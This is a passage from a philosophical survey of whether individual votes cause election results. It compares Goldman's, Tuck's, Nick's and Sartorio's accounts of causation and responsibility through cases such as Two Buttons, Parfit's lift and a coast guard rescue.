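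The formula holds the opposing votes fixed, so it counts only the votes needed to beat the 3,999 that the loser actually received. But Tuck's description of the piles suggests a larger set. Suppose that the clerks have counted 4,000 ballots for the winner and 2,666 for the loser, which leaves 3,333 uncounted. If all of those were for the loser, the loser would win by almost 2,000 votes. In a two-candidate race, a candidate is certain to win only once their pile contains more than half of all the ballots. That is 5,000 votes here, which raises *g* to 5,000/6,000, or five-sixths.

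| Votes for winner and loser | *g* with opposing votes held fixed | *g* if the set must be a majority of all ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 and 3,999 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 62 million and 58 million | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 million and 4 million | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 and 3,999 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The last row comes from Jason Brennan's *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting* (2009), which holds the opposing votes fixed and gets 40 per cent. Brennan and Sayre-McCord also hold them fixed. Tuck's own words fit the larger set better. The passage about the piles refers to a majority, and the lecture describes a pile big enough "to guarantee" a win. Tuck also claims in the lecture that in a two-person race the chance of being in the effective set "must by definition be more than 50%". This is false if the opposing votes are held fixed, as the 40 per cent figure shows, but true if the set must be a majority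 of all ballots, because more than half of all ballots is always more than half of the winner's votes.

The larger set of 5,000 votes is not minimally sufficient, though, because only 3,999 people voted for the loser and the winner needed just 4,000. It becomes minimally sufficient only if one ignores how everybody else voted. The smaller set is minimally sufficient, but nothing happens in the count when the winner's pile reaches 4,000. The library vote avoids this problem because the motion needs five votes however many members oppose it.

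### Why other people's support matters

Tuck concludes that voting is rational only when enough other people are likely to vote the same way. He writes, in a sentence that Amadae quotes, that joining in makes sense up to the threshold "if those thresholds can be reached". Olson thinks other people's help makes one's own contribution less important, whereas Tuck thinks nobody's contribution can succeed without that help.

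Suppose that a member of the library committee favours closure and expects the clerk to call the names in a random order. If only three other members favour closure, the motion fails, so the member's vote cannot help cause it to pass. If four others do, the member's vote is pivotal. If five others do, the member's chance of being among the first five supporters is 5/6, and if all eight others do, it is 5/9. A vote is most likely to be a cause when support is just large enough, and somewhat less likely when there is more support than needed. In a large electorate, where nobody can predict the total exactly, a voter who wants to help cause a win may do better with a comfortable lead than in a close race, because the voter's side is more likely to lose a close race.

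Tuck's account gives little encouragement to supporters of a candidate who is certain to lose. Runciman notes that Tuck says little about them beyond accepting that their motives may be complicated. Runciman suggests that a respectable losing vote can show others that there is something to build on. If two people turn up to lift a lifeboat that needs six, news of it may bring more people next time. That would give supporters a reason to vote that doesn't depend on helping to win this election.

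In the lecture, Tuck adds that when a vote is sufficient but not necessary, the voter must also want to be the one who brings about the result. Someone who wants only the result has no particular reason to vote. Jason Brennan reads *Free Riding* as making the bolder claim that even such a person has a reason, and objects that this person would get the same result by abstaining. The objection does not apply to the lecture, where Tuck limits his claim to people who care about taking part.

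### Whether the order of counting matters

Goldman recognized that early votes might seem to pre-empt later ones. He answers, in a passage Brennan and Sayre-McCord quote, that election rules set aside the order in which votes are cast and treat them all "on an equal basis". Even in a roll call of the United States House or Senate, he says, the clerk continues after the result is clear, because votes do not officially register until all the members have answered. The rules turn what looks like pre-emption into overdetermination. Applied to the library vote, this would make F a cause after all.

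Elections spread over several time zones fit this picture less well. People in Hawaii may still be voting when votes further east have decided who will be president, and on Tuck's account those later votes do not cause the win. adambrown.info's *Wright causation in tort law*, a set of reading notes, quotes Goldman as calling such elections "flawed executions of the traditional conceptualization of elections". Goldman could also reply that he divides a presidential election into two steps, and a late voter in Hawaii still helps to choose Hawaii's electors.

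Nick uses the 2000 presidential election to show that the idea of simultaneous voting does not always fit practice. On election night, television networks used exit polls to announce that Al Gore had won Florida, then withdrew the announcement. They later declared George W. Bush the winner, and Gore privately conceded. Gore then caught up late in the count, and the networks had to retract their declaration and Gore his concession. Bush eventually won the state by a few hundred votes.

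These announcements are only a weak objection to Goldman's view. They were predictions, and their failure shows that the result did not depend on them. Nick's more general point is stronger. If one country declared a winner as soon as a candidate had enough votes, while another waited until the clerks had counted every ballot, it would be odd if every supporter of the winner were a cause in the second country but only some were in the first. Nick accepts this consequence, arguing that how an election works naturally affects who causes its result.

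That seems right about some rules but not about every fact of counting. In the Roman roll call, the order of voting is part of how the election works. The result is open until the deciding voter steps forward, and the people still in line after that never vote. In a modern election, all the ballots are in the boxes before the count begins, and under the usual rules the candidate with the most valid ballots wins. Counting reveals who won, and the order in which the clerks count the ballots doesn't change the result.

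Suppose two teams of clerks count copies of the same ballots at the same time, in different orders. Both find 6,000 votes for the winner and 3,999 for the loser, but the first 5,000 ballots in the winner's pile differ between the two counts. If the order of counting decided who was a cause, some voters would have helped to elect the winner according to one count but not the other. Tuck's rule about recounts doesn't settle which count to use, because neither came later. The better conclusion is that neither group of 5,000 voters has a better claim to have elected the winner than the winner's other voters do.

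Tuck could reply that ballots don't put anyone in office until someone counts them. This is true, but officials usually declare a winner after counting all the ballots, so their declaration depends on the full totals, not on when one candidate's pile passed the halfway mark. The case would be different if the law required them to stop counting at that point.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord suspect that Goldman and Tuck may be thinking about different kinds of case, and that each might agree with the other about the cases the other has in mind. That would settle the library vote, where the answer depends on whether the motion passes with the fifth vote or only when the clerk closes the roll. It would not remove the disagreement about British elections, because Tuck explicitly applies his account to piles of ballots.

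When the two accounts differ, Brennan and Sayre-McCord side with Tuck for two reasons. They think that many group decisions lack the convention Goldman relies on, and they find *g* easier to compare with *h* than Goldman's probability, which is 1 for anyone sure to have voted for the winner. The first reason supports Tuck's account only where the convention is missing, and the second is about convenience. If no set of ballots took precedence in the 62-million-vote victory, 0.94 is just the share of the winner's votes that victory required, not a voter's chance of having belonged to such a set.

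Nick suggests that someone who votes for a bad candidate may deserve blame even if their vote falls outside the effective set. One reason is that the voter took a risk. People who vote late in the day, or in a district that counts slowly, cannot be sure that their votes will come too late to matter, since a delay in another constituency could change the order. The voter has also increased the winner's margin, and a politician who wins by a landslide may claim a stronger mandate. If these arguments work, two supporters of the same bad candidate can be equally to blame even though only one of them helped to cause the win. Nick also sees moral reasons to prefer elections that treat all votes as simultaneous, because they give every voter the same standing.

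### Voting as a way of acting

Tuck (2024), in *Active and Passive Citizens*, gives a larger place in politics to the wish to be a cause. The book defends individual agency as the essence of democracy. Its title comes from the Abbé Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution. He distinguished active citizens, who could vote, from passive citizens, who had legal protection but no part in choosing the government. Tuck thinks modern theories of democracy have turned everyone into passive citizens by putting so much weight on courts, representatives and other institutions that act on people's behalf.

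In his 2019 lecture of the same title, Tuck connects this complaint to the theory of voting. He argues that Downs and his successors wrongly treated a vote like a payment in a market. People have no good reason to pay for something they would get for free, but they may have a good reason to vote for a law that would pass without them, because they may want to live under laws they helped to make. King's College London's *Professor Richard Tuck Delivers YTL Annual Lecture* (2019) calls this the "agentive" value of voting. It differs from the instrumental value of getting a good result and the expressive value of showing support.

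Citizens who vote against a law are a problem for this account, because their votes are not in any set that passed it. Tuck answers that lawmaking has two stages. The members of an assembly first vote, and then, because they have all accepted majority rule, they jointly enact whatever the majority chose. If custom required every member to sign the new law, the outvoted members would sign it too, but outsiders who approved of it would not. Tuck similarly argues that a reluctant member who stayed with the crowd that stormed the Bastille took part in what it did, while an enthusiastic bystander did not.

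The two-stage answer counts many more people as agents than *Free Riding* did, but their agency no longer depends on a sufficient set of votes. If taking part is enough to make the law one's own, it hardly matters whether one's ballot was counted early or late, or even whether it was for the winning side. The answer therefore does not help to show that any particular vote caused the result.

The 2024 book includes comments by four political theorists, Simone Chambers, Joshua Cohen, John Ferejohn and Melissa Schwartzberg. Ferejohn (2024), in *Tuck's Democracy*, reads Tuck as claiming that citizens can see themselves as causally responsible for the laws, or at least for new ones. He thinks the appeal of Tuck's democracy depends on people regarding themselves as morally obliged to vote and to play an active part in making the laws. He finds majority rule of this kind "more dangerous than alluring"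 without that sense of obligation. In the lecture, people who do not care about being agents merely lack one reason to vote, whereas on Ferejohn's reading their indifference threatens the whole system.

Ekins, a legal scholar who replied to the 2019 lecture in *The dynamics and objects of democratic agency*, rejects the premise that people can be justly subject only to laws they have made. He also thinks the decisive agent in a democracy is the people as a whole, not the individual voter or the majority. In his view, the whole group adopts majority voting to settle what it will do, so someone can vote for one option and still agree that "we" chose the other. If Ekins is right, an electorate can choose a government without each member having chosen it, and Tuck needs a further argument to show that an individual voter was a cause.

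## Whether belonging to a group that caused a result makes each member a cause

Ekins's reply to Tuck raises a problem for Goldman as well, because perhaps five million voters can cause a win without each of them having caused it. A short inference leads to Goldman's conclusion:

1. The people who voted for the winner together caused the result.
2. So each of them was a cause of the result.

The inference that each member of a group caused a result because the group did seems safe when a candidate wins by one vote, since every vote for the winner is pivotal and, as Brennan and Sayre-McCord point out, each supporter can be said to have brought about the victory. The inference needs a defence when the margin is larger, because no single vote is then pivotal.

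### Two shooters and a crowded lift

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed, so each shooter, like a member of Goldman's firing squad, can say that the victim would have died anyway. But it seems absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit traces this conclusion to a mistake in "moral mathematics", the assumption that when an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that one act matter. He thinks people should also consider the effects of the set of acts it belongs to.

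In another of Parfit's cases, a hundred people are in a well that is slowly filling with water. The weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise them in a lift. Five people jump on, so any one of them could have stayed off without affecting the rescue. Nick, who applies both cases to elections, thinks it would be odd to praise four people for saving the hundred but praise nobody when a fifth joins in. If the extra weight doesn't make the lift rise any faster, this case is more like an election than Goldman's snowbank case is, because every push on the snowbank made the work a little easier.

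However, the mistake Parfit identifies concerns right and wrong, not causation. The shooters may both have acted wrongly because they *together* killed someone, but it doesn't follow that each shot was a cause of the death. Nick goes further and holds that people are causally responsible for their contribution to a set of acts that brings about a result.

Parfit's moral claim is also open to dispute. *Overdetermination and Obligation* denies that the wrongness of an act depends directly on the consequences of the group of acts it belongs to, and suggests that the agents' intentions matter instead in these cases. If that is right, one can condemn both shooters for what they meant to do without deciding whether either shot was a cause.

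### When staying at home passes the test

Nick relies on Wright's NESS test to argue that when a group causes a result, each member is a cause. If an election treats all votes as simultaneous, every vote for the winner passes the test, as the votes for closing the library did. Unlike Goldman's rule, the test can also count a person's absence as a cause, because Wright's sets can contain any actual condition, while Goldman's contain only votes.

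Suppose the library committee's motion passes whenever more members vote for it than against it. Four members vote for closure, two vote against, and three are absent. The four votes alone do not guarantee closure, since the other five members could all have voted against it. The four votes and two of the absences do guarantee it, because at most three members are left to oppose it. Without either of those absences, the guarantee fails, since the vote could be tied at four to four. Each absence is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, just as each vote for closure is. A vote against closure is never a necessary element, because it never makes closure more secure.

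Nick concludes that non-voters are causes of the result when there were enough of them to have changed it by voting. There are enough in most real elections, even when turnout is fairly high. The only citizens who are not causes are those who voted against the winner and non-voters who were too few to change the result. Nick considers this a major advantage because it explains how people who fail to vote can share causal responsibility.

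The condition about numbers is stricter than the NESS test. Suppose the committee passes the motion by five votes to two, with two members absent. If both absentees had voted against it, the motion would still have passed by five to four. But four of the five votes in favour and the two absences form a sufficient set, which would not be sufficient without both absences. The absences therefore pass the test even though the absentees could not have saved the library. The NESS test does not require that a group could have changed the result, though Nick could add that as a separate rule.

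Nick counts every non-voter as a cause of the bad candidate's win, whichever side the person favoured. This also has the odd result that a supporter of the bad candidate is a cause of the win whether they vote or stay at home.

*The Causal and the Moral* (Sartorio 2003) defends the principle that if something caused a result, its absence would not have caused that result as well. One supporting case involves a runaway train heading for someone stuck on the tracks. A bystander flips a switch and sends the train onto a side track, which rejoins the main line before it reaches the victim. Flipping the switch changed the train's route but, intuitively, did not cause the death, and leaving the switch alone would have contributed just as much. If the principle is right, supporters' voting and their staying at home cannot both help cause the candidate's win.

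### Two buttons and an explosion

Ridge takes an objection to Goldman from Sartorio's *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004) and explains it with an analogy. A whole can weigh more than five pounds even if none of its parts does. Inferring that a part has a property because the whole has it is the fallacy of division. Ridge suggests that causation may be similar, so that a group of voters can cause a result even if no single voter does.

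The analogy shows that what is true of a group need not be true of its members, but it doesn't show that votes are an example. A bag of twenty apples can weigh ten pounds when no apple weighs more than five, but each apple still supplies part of the weight. Goldman likewise claims only that each vote is a *partial* cause. He also doesn't argue simply from the whole to the part, since his definition requires each vote to belong to a minimally sufficient set.

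Sartorio doesn't mention weight in her own argument, which is narrower than Ridge's version. She denies that people who abstain are causes of the result but leaves open whether people who vote for the winner are.

In one example from the 2004 paper, an audience member sits completely still at the end of a wonderful concert, and a man named Jim decides that this person is rude. Clapping takes two hands, so moving only the left hand or only the right would not have changed Jim's mind. Sartorio thinks that the failure to clap caused Jim's belief, and that failure is different from the failure to move the left hand or the failure to move the right.

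The main example is a case Sartorio calls Two Buttons. A dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless someone seals the room, which requires two buttons to be pressed at the same moment. Two workers, here called Ann and Ben, are each in charge of one button. They are in separate rooms and have no time to contact each other, but both know what they should do. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the chemical explodes.

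In a variant called Two Buttons-One Stuck, Ann again reads the magazine, but nobody is in the other room. A machine is supposed to press button B, but the button sticks. Sartorio argues as follows, using "responsible" to mean morally responsible.

1. Ann is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
2. Ann's failure to press button A did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons-One Stuck.
3. If that failure did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons-One Stuck, it did not cause it in Two Buttons either.
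4. So Ann's failure to press button A did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons.
5. Nothing else that Ann did or failed to do caused it.
6. So a person can be responsible for a result without having caused it.

The argument for premise 1 is that if Ann were not responsible, Ben could offer the same excuse, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because two people behaved badly. Sartorio accepts that luck can clear a person of responsibility for a harm. If the wind blows a gunman's bullet off course and lightning kills the intended victim at the same moment, the gunman is not responsible for the death. But when two people's wrongs together lead to a harm, they should not clear both people of responsibility. When button B is stuck, however, Ann does seem to have been lucky. She is to blame for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself.

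Premise 3 rests on the similarity between the two cases. Button B stays up in both, and whether a person or a machine was in charge of it seems irrelevant to the effects of Ann's failure. Similarly, if two rocks hit a window at once, the causal role of one rock does not depend on whether a person or a catapult threw the other. Sartorio thinks premise 5 is clearly true.

Defenders of the NESS test should reject premise 2, because Ann's failure was enough to ensure that the room stayed open, whatever happened to button B. Sartorio grants that a theory on which causes are sufficient conditions will probably count Ann's failure as a cause in both cases, while a simple counterfactual theory will count it as a cause in neither. The choice therefore depends on what else we must accept if we say that Ann's failure was a cause.

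Sartorio argues that counting Ann's failure to press button A as a cause of the explosion would make far too many other omissions causes. Pressing the button would have prevented the explosion only if button B had not been stuck. If her failure is a cause anyway, then a swimmer who does not try to rescue a drowning child causes the child's death, even if sharks would have made the rescue impossible. Likewise, a surgeon who does not operate causes a patient's death, even if the tumour is too deep to remove. The number of obstacles shouldn't matter, and almost anything can be an obstacle. Suppose someone in Wisconsin does not take an umbrella to work, and a friend's plant dies in Argentina the next day. The plant would have lived if the person had taken the umbrella and a man called Larry had been disposed, in that event, to fly to Argentina and water it. Larry's lack of that disposition is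 one more obstacle, so by this reasoning any omission is a cause of whatever follows it.

This problem is worse than a familiar one about omissions. If a plant died because its owner did not water it, it also seems to have died because the Queen of England did not water it. But the Queen could at least have saved the plant by watering it, whereas taking an umbrella to work in Wisconsin would not have helped it.

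Nick's partial answer is that the rules of an election determine which acts bear on the result, so one could allow only votes and abstentions into the sets. That would exclude the umbrella, but it doesn't help with the swimmer, because attempting a rescue does bear on whether a child drowns. Anyone who counts abstainers as causes under the NESS test must therefore either count the swimmer too or explain the difference.

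The button example is harder to use against Goldman, because he faults abstainers for failing to vote for the opponent when they could have, and does not treat abstentions themselves as causes. Sartorio answers in a note that one more vote for the loser would not have counteracted the win, just as pressing button A alone would not have counteracted the explosion. But pressing one button leaves the room as open as before, while one more vote for the loser reduces the winner's margin, like an extra pull in Goldman's tug of war.

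### Responsibility through the group

If neither worker's failure caused the explosion, something else about the buttons must have. Sartorio thinks it was the workers' failure, as a pair, to press both buttons. This failure occurs in three of the four combinations of pressing and not pressing, and those are exactly the three in which the chemical explodes. It differs from both workers failing to press, which occurs in only one combination.

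It may seem strange that the pair's failure to press both buttons was a cause when Ann's failure to press button A was not, since Ann's failure guarantees the pair's. Sartorio answers with the case of a child who learns that people are mortal and cries because Grandpa will die someday, not knowing that he has just died of a heart attack. Grandpa's death guarantees that he was mortal, but the child is crying because he was mortal, not because he died.

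Sartorio then replaces the idea that people are responsible only for results they caused. On the new principle, they must be responsible for something that caused the result. That cause may be their own act or omission, or the behaviour of a group they belong to. Ann is partly responsible for the pair's failure to press both buttons, and that failure caused the explosion.

If the principle covered everything, Ann would also have to be responsible for a cause of the pair's failure, then for a cause of that cause, and so on without end. Sartorio avoids this regress by limiting the principle to outcomes in the outside world, such as explosions and deaths, which do not include failures to act. The pair's failure depended entirely on two people behaving badly, which is the reason for holding Ann responsible for it and also the reason for premise 1. When button B is stuck, the mechanical fault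 seems to remove Ann's responsibility, though Sartorio says a full explanation would require a deeper study of moral luck.

### Fifty people who stayed at home

Sartorio applies the principle to an election with 100 potential voters. A bad candidate gets 30 votes and a good candidate gets 20. The other 50, who would all have voted for the good candidate, stay at home. The good candidate needs 11 more votes to win. On this view, no single abstention causes the defeat, but the fact that the good candidate does not get 11 more votes from those 50 people does. If each abstainer is partly responsible for that fact, each is partly responsible for the defeat.

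The argument for holding each abstainer responsible is that somebody must be responsible for the missing votes, and no abstainer is more responsible than another. A critic could reply that only the group is responsible. Sartorio doubts that a group can ever be responsible when none of its members is, and points out that philosophers who think it can have in mind cases where every member has an excuse, such as a society whose living members all grew up regarding a serious injustice as normal. People who couldn't be bothered to vote have no such excuse.

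Fewer non-voters are to blame on this account than on Nick's, because someone who would have voted for the bad candidate was never a possible source of the 11 votes. An abstainer's responsibility also depends on why other people stayed at home. If a blizzard trapped 41 of the 50, the remaining nine could have raised the good candidate's total only to 29, so they are in much the same position as Ann when button B is stuck. If it trapped only 39, the remaining 11 could have elected the good candidate, and each of them is partly responsible for the defeat. Whether someone who ignored the election is partly responsible can therefore depend on whether the snow trapped two other people. Sartorio accepts that this kind of luck exists, but many people will find it hard to accept here.

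The principle can also cover people who voted for the winner. The bad candidate with five million votes won because at least 4,000,001 people voted that way. That fact passes the counterfactual test, although no single vote does. Treating this kind of fact as the cause also avoids the complication that Goldman found in Lewis's treatment of the snowbank, because the car would not have moved if fewer than three friends had pushed.

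Ridge uses the principle to defend voting without relying on Goldman's view of causation. A person who votes for the better candidate is part of a joint act that may cause a good result, while an abstainer may be part of a joint omission that causes a bad one. Sartorio does not fully explain how an individual becomes responsible for what a group does. Ridge suggests that taking part knowingly, when one could have done otherwise, may be enough to make one responsible.

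### People who never coordinate

The 2004 argument was about omissions. *Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right* (2012), also by Sartorio, argues, against the legal philosopher Michael Moore, that omissions can make people responsible in cases of overdetermination. Moore thinks that people can be responsible in these cases for what they do but not for what they fail to do, because omissions cannot be causes.

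In *A good cause* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), Sartorio returns to the problem with people who act without knowing about each other. In one case, a trolley is heading towards someone trapped on the track, but a break in the main track would derail it before it reaches them. One person, wanting the victim to die, switches the trolley onto a side track that goes around the break. At the same moment, a second person with the same aim repairs the break. The trolley takes the side track and kills the victim.

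One person repaired a broken main track, and another switched a trolley onto a side track that led to the same victim. If neither had acted, the victim would have lived. But once the main track was repaired, the switch changed only the trolley's route, and the repair made no difference because the trolley took the side track. Sartorio concludes that neither act was a cause by itself. The same holds if a lazy swimmer ignores a drowning child while someone else releases sharks to prevent any rescue. The swimmer could not have saved the child, and the sharks stopped no rescue because the swimmer never tried.

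In each case, Sartorio thinks, the cause is an "either-or" fact, such as the fact that either the first person switched the trolley or the second repaired the track. The two acts together are not the cause, because a whole can contribute to a result only if at least one of its parts does. An either-or fact can contribute even if neither alternative does, because the alternatives are not its parts. Similarly, someone hoping for a red shirt may be happy to get a scarlet one because it is red, not because it is scarlet, even though being red is just a matter of being scarlet, crimson or some other shade.

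Some philosophers think either-or facts are too unnatural to be causes. Sartorio replies that omissions are like this too, since failing to rescue a child amounts to eating an ice cream, reading a book or doing anything else except attempting a rescue. Even if neither omissions nor either-or facts are strictly causes, they can still help explain a result, and that may be enough for responsibility. Günther (2017), in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, accepts that either-or causes exist and revises a formal definition of causation to include them.

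A more serious worry is that either-or facts could replace ordinary causes everywhere. Suppose two people throw rocks at a window and the faster rock breaks it. The window would still have broken without the faster throw, but not if neither person had thrown. Even so, the person who threw the faster rock clearly broke the window. Sartorio therefore looks for an either-or cause only when individual contributions don't explain the result well. The faster throw does explain the break, because a physical process runs from it to the broken glass.

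The later paper mostly extends the earlier view. It still holds that people can be responsible for a result by being responsible for a group-level cause of it, but it applies this to actions as well as omissions. It also limits how often such causes are needed. In a note, Sartorio says the argument need not apply to firing squads, since a process runs from each shot to the victim's injuries.

Votes for the winner seem closer to the firing squad than to the switch and the repaired track. Each ballot adds one to the total on which the result depends although, unlike a bullet, no ballot is enough by itself. Sartorio's claim about wholes and parts also gives Goldman some unexpected support. If the votes for the winner together caused the win, then at least one of them must have contributed. When the rules treat all votes as simultaneous, no vote for the winner has a better claim to have contributed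 than another. Schaffer (2003) similarly describes two rocks that strike a window together as causally on a par. Since at least one vote for the winner must have contributed, all of them did.

An opponent can reply that the only cause was the fact that at least 4,000,001 people voted for the candidate, and that individual votes are not parts of that fact. But under Sartorio's later rule, one should turn to such a fact only when individual contributions don't explain the result, and here they seem to explain it. The case for calling an abstainer a cause is much weaker, because an abstainer adds nothing to the count and one more vote for the loser would not have changed the winner.

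The table sets out what the four accounts imply when a candidate wins with votes to spare.

| | Someone who voted for the winner | Someone who voted for the loser | Someone who abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goldman** | A partial cause, whatever the margin | Not a cause, because the vote worked against the win | The abstention is not a cause, but the person is causally responsible in a broad sense for not opposing the winner |
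| **Tuck** | A cause only if the vote was in the set that settled the election | Not a cause of the win | Not a cause |
| **Nick** | A cause if the election treats votes as simultaneous; otherwise only if the vote came before the winner had enough | Not a cause | A cause if enough people abstained to have changed the result |
| **Sartorio** | Perhaps a cause; may be responsible through the group either way | Not part of the group behaviour that caused the win | Not a cause, but partly responsible if enough people who preferred the loser could have voted and chose not to |

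## Whether being a cause of a result is a reason to take part

Even if Goldman is right that everyone who votes for a winning candidate helps to cause the win, it doesn't follow that anyone should vote. Goldman adds that credit for a good result is worth having, and Tuck adds that people want to bring about the result themselves. Both answers face a problem when joining a large effort that will succeed anyway means neglecting a smaller task that nobody else will do.

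### The voter who could leave town

Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine an election with very high moral stakes, in which 60 per cent of voters will probably back the better candidate. One of these supporters could do the community a modest good, but only by being out of town on election day and missing the vote.

Suppose a million people vote, the better candidate's win gives the community 1,000 units of benefit, and the trip adds one unit. A supporter who stays to vote has about a two-thirds chance of helping to cause the win by Tuck's measure, *g*, and is almost certain to do so on Goldman's account. A supporter who takes the trip has no part in the win. But the candidate wins either way, so the community gets 1,001 units if the supporter takes the trip and 1,000 if the supporter stays. Brennan and Sayre-McCord conclude that the supporter should go, and it is hard to see why the community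 would want anything else.

Goldman or Tuck could object that nobody knows for certain who will win. Brennan and Sayre-McCord accept this, but the uncertainty is a reason to stay only to the extent that one more vote makes a win more likely. With the numbers above, the vote would have to raise the candidate's chance of winning by more than 1 in 1,000. That increase is in effect *h*, the probability of casting a pivotal vote, so this defence of staying relies on the old calculus of voting rather than on a new view of causation.

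The philosopher Christopher Freiman thinks most people should spend less time on politics and more on helping others directly. In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, he describes a driver who, on the way to the polls, sees a baseball hit a child in the eye. If the driver stopped to help and missed the vote, few people would call that the wrong choice, however important the election was.

### Seven coast guards

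Brennan and Sayre-McCord's other case is set at a coast guard station, where seven people are on call when two distress calls come in, one from a ship with 140 people aboard and one from a boat with a single person. The station has a large rescue boat that needs a crew of six and a small one that needs only one. If all seven go to the ship, they save 140 people, but if the seventh takes the small boat to the single person instead, they save 141.

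Anyone who wants to be a cause of something important should nevertheless join the large boat. Seven guards can form seven different crews of six, and each guard belongs to six of them, so on Goldman's account a seventh guard who joins is certain to be a contributory cause of saving 140 people. On Tuck's account only six of the seven are causes, but if nothing singles out the surplus guard, each has a 6 in 7 chance of being a cause.

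Brennan and Sayre-McCord measure the credit by supposing that each rescued person pays the crew a fixed sum. At $100 per person, a crew of seven on the large boat earns $14,000, or $2,000 each, while the guard on the small boat earns $100. The gap is wider if each rescuer can claim credit for the whole rescue. Each guard therefore prefers the large boat, and if they all act on that preference, the person in the small boat drowns.

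The guards could solve the problem by pooling the money. If all seven shared the $14,100 from both rescues, each would get about $14 more than if they had all gone to the ship. But they can't pool moral satisfaction or public esteem, because people get these for what they themselves have done.

The seventh guard's choice should depend on how likely the large boat is to need a spare, since one of the other six might fall ill or go overboard. If the chance of this, which corresponds to *h*, is greater than 1 in 140, and the rescue would then fail without a replacement, the seventh guard should go in the large boat. Otherwise, the small boat is the better choice.

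The magazine Philosophy Now retells a variant of Parfit's lift case, in which four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth rescuer would then step onto the platform. Going elsewhere would raise the total saved from 100 to 110. But if the four on the platform divide the credit equally, staying looks better, because the person would be credited with saving 25 people instead of ten.

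### The demon's referendum

*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, describes a case in which a voter knows that one more vote won't change the result. A trustworthy demon holds a referendum on whether to blow up the world. The demon will spare the world if at least 50 people vote against destroying it, but will also torture one puppy for each person who votes that way. A voter with X-ray vision sees that there are already 50 votes against. Another would save nobody and would cause one more puppy to be tortured. Chappell thinks that the voter should refuse to vote or spoil the ballot, and that even a vote for destruction would be fine, since it can't bring destruction about.

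One could reply that torture is bad enough to outweigh even a strong reason. Chappell therefore suggests replacing the puppy with a lollipop that the voter would have to give up, and thinks the extra vote would still be a mistake. If he is right, and the value of helping to cause a result is proportional to the value of the result, the proportion must be almost zero. In a world of eight billion people, even a billionth of the value of saving everyone equals the value of saving eight lives, which is more than enough reason to give up a lollipop.

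As it stands, the demon case is a bigger problem for Goldman's account than for Tuck's. The world is already safe when the 51st vote arrives, so Tuck would not count that vote as a cause. Goldman might not either, unless the demon's rules treat all the votes as simultaneous. But if the demon shuffles the ballots and stops counting at 50, the extra vote, though still pointless, has a 50 in 51 chance of being among those that saved the world.

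In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, Sam Fullhart considers this kind of implication a decisive reason to reject Goldman's and Tuck's approach. Fullhart thinks nobody should go to considerable trouble to be involved in a good result that is certain to happen anyway. Chappell still sees a point in cooperation and, following the philosopher Donald Regan, thinks people should be ready to work with anyone else who is willing, so that together they get the best result they can. If 51 people followed this advice, 50 would vote and the other would keep the lollipop.

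### Wanting to be a cause

Brennan and Sayre-McCord conclude that people who vote just to leave their mark on history should vote for whoever is likely to win, since a vote for the loser can't help to cause a win. On Goldman's account, a vote for a candidate with a 95 per cent chance of winning is 19 times as likely to be a cause of the result as a vote for the rival. Brennan and Sayre-McCord compare a voter who just wants to leave a mark to a new university dean who makes changes partly for the pleasure of making them, without caring much whether they are improvements.

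Goldman can avoid most of this objection, because a vote that helps to elect the worse candidate earns blame. Tuck's voters also want a particular side to win, not just to be on the winning side. But when there are more than two candidates, these accounts again give voters a reason to back likely winners. Ridge imagines a race between candidates called Horrible, Acceptable and Great, in which only 1 or 2 per cent of voters support Great. A vote for Great has almost no chance of helping to cause a win, while a vote for Acceptable has a decent chance of helping to cause a tolerable one.

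Many people believe that a vote for a hopeless candidate is wasted. Ridge thinks an account close to Goldman's offers the best chance of justifying that belief, and counts this in the account's favour. The justification is incomplete, because supporters of a hopeless candidate such as Great may want to send the larger parties a message, and together they may succeed.

Jason Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that Tuck is right about causes, and asks whether voting is therefore rational. For people who want to be causes, he thinks the answer depends on how much they want it and what else they could do with the time. If being a cause of the win is worth $50 to a voter, and spending election day watching the three *Godfather* films is worth $40, voting is the better choice only if *g* is more than 0.8. Voting is worth $47 when *g* is 0.94, but only about $33 when *g* is two-thirds, which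 is less than the films are worth.

Tuck's theory of causation does not determine whether the right figure is $50 or 50 cents. Brennan considers dividing the value of the result among the votes that caused it. If Barack Obama's victory in 2008 was worth $10 trillion more to the public than John McCain's would have been, each of those votes would be worth almost $150,000. Tuck rightly rejects this method. In the coast guard example, it would credit each of six rescuers with more than 23 lives, which would again favour the large boat.

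Brennan also objects that people who care only about who wins could just as well abstain. This objection concerns Tuck's idea of rationality, which seems to be that an act is rational if it is an effective way of getting what one wants. Brennan thinks this can't be right, because a rational choice is the one with the best prospects, given everything the person wants. A cancer patient who takes a $1 drug that works 99.999 per cent of the time has chosen rationally even if the drug fails, while staking $100,000 on a one-in-a-million chance of winning an extra $1 is foolish even if the bet pays off. Someone who wants a candidate to win and also wants to watch television can have both by staying at home. So one can accept Tuck's view of causes and still agree with Olson about voting.

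### What Goldman and Tuck could reply

Tuck concedes that "I am probably the only person able to do it" can be a good reason for doing something. Brennan and Sayre-McCord, who quote the remark, wonder whether their disagreement with him is partly a matter of emphasis. This reason applies to the voter who could leave town, since nobody else can make the trip. It applies less clearly to the coast guards, because at first any of the seven could take the small boat. The remaining guard becomes the only person who can save the lone sailor only after the other six have boarded the large boat.

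Even then, Tuck has to explain why this reason outweighs a 6 in 7 chance of helping to save 140 people. If each rescuer gets full credit, that chance is worth 120 lives (six-sevenths of 140). Saving a life that nobody else will save would therefore have to count more than 120 times as much as helping to save a life that others will save anyway. Most people would probably accept that, but they would then be conceding that being a cause matters very little when others will produce the result anyway.

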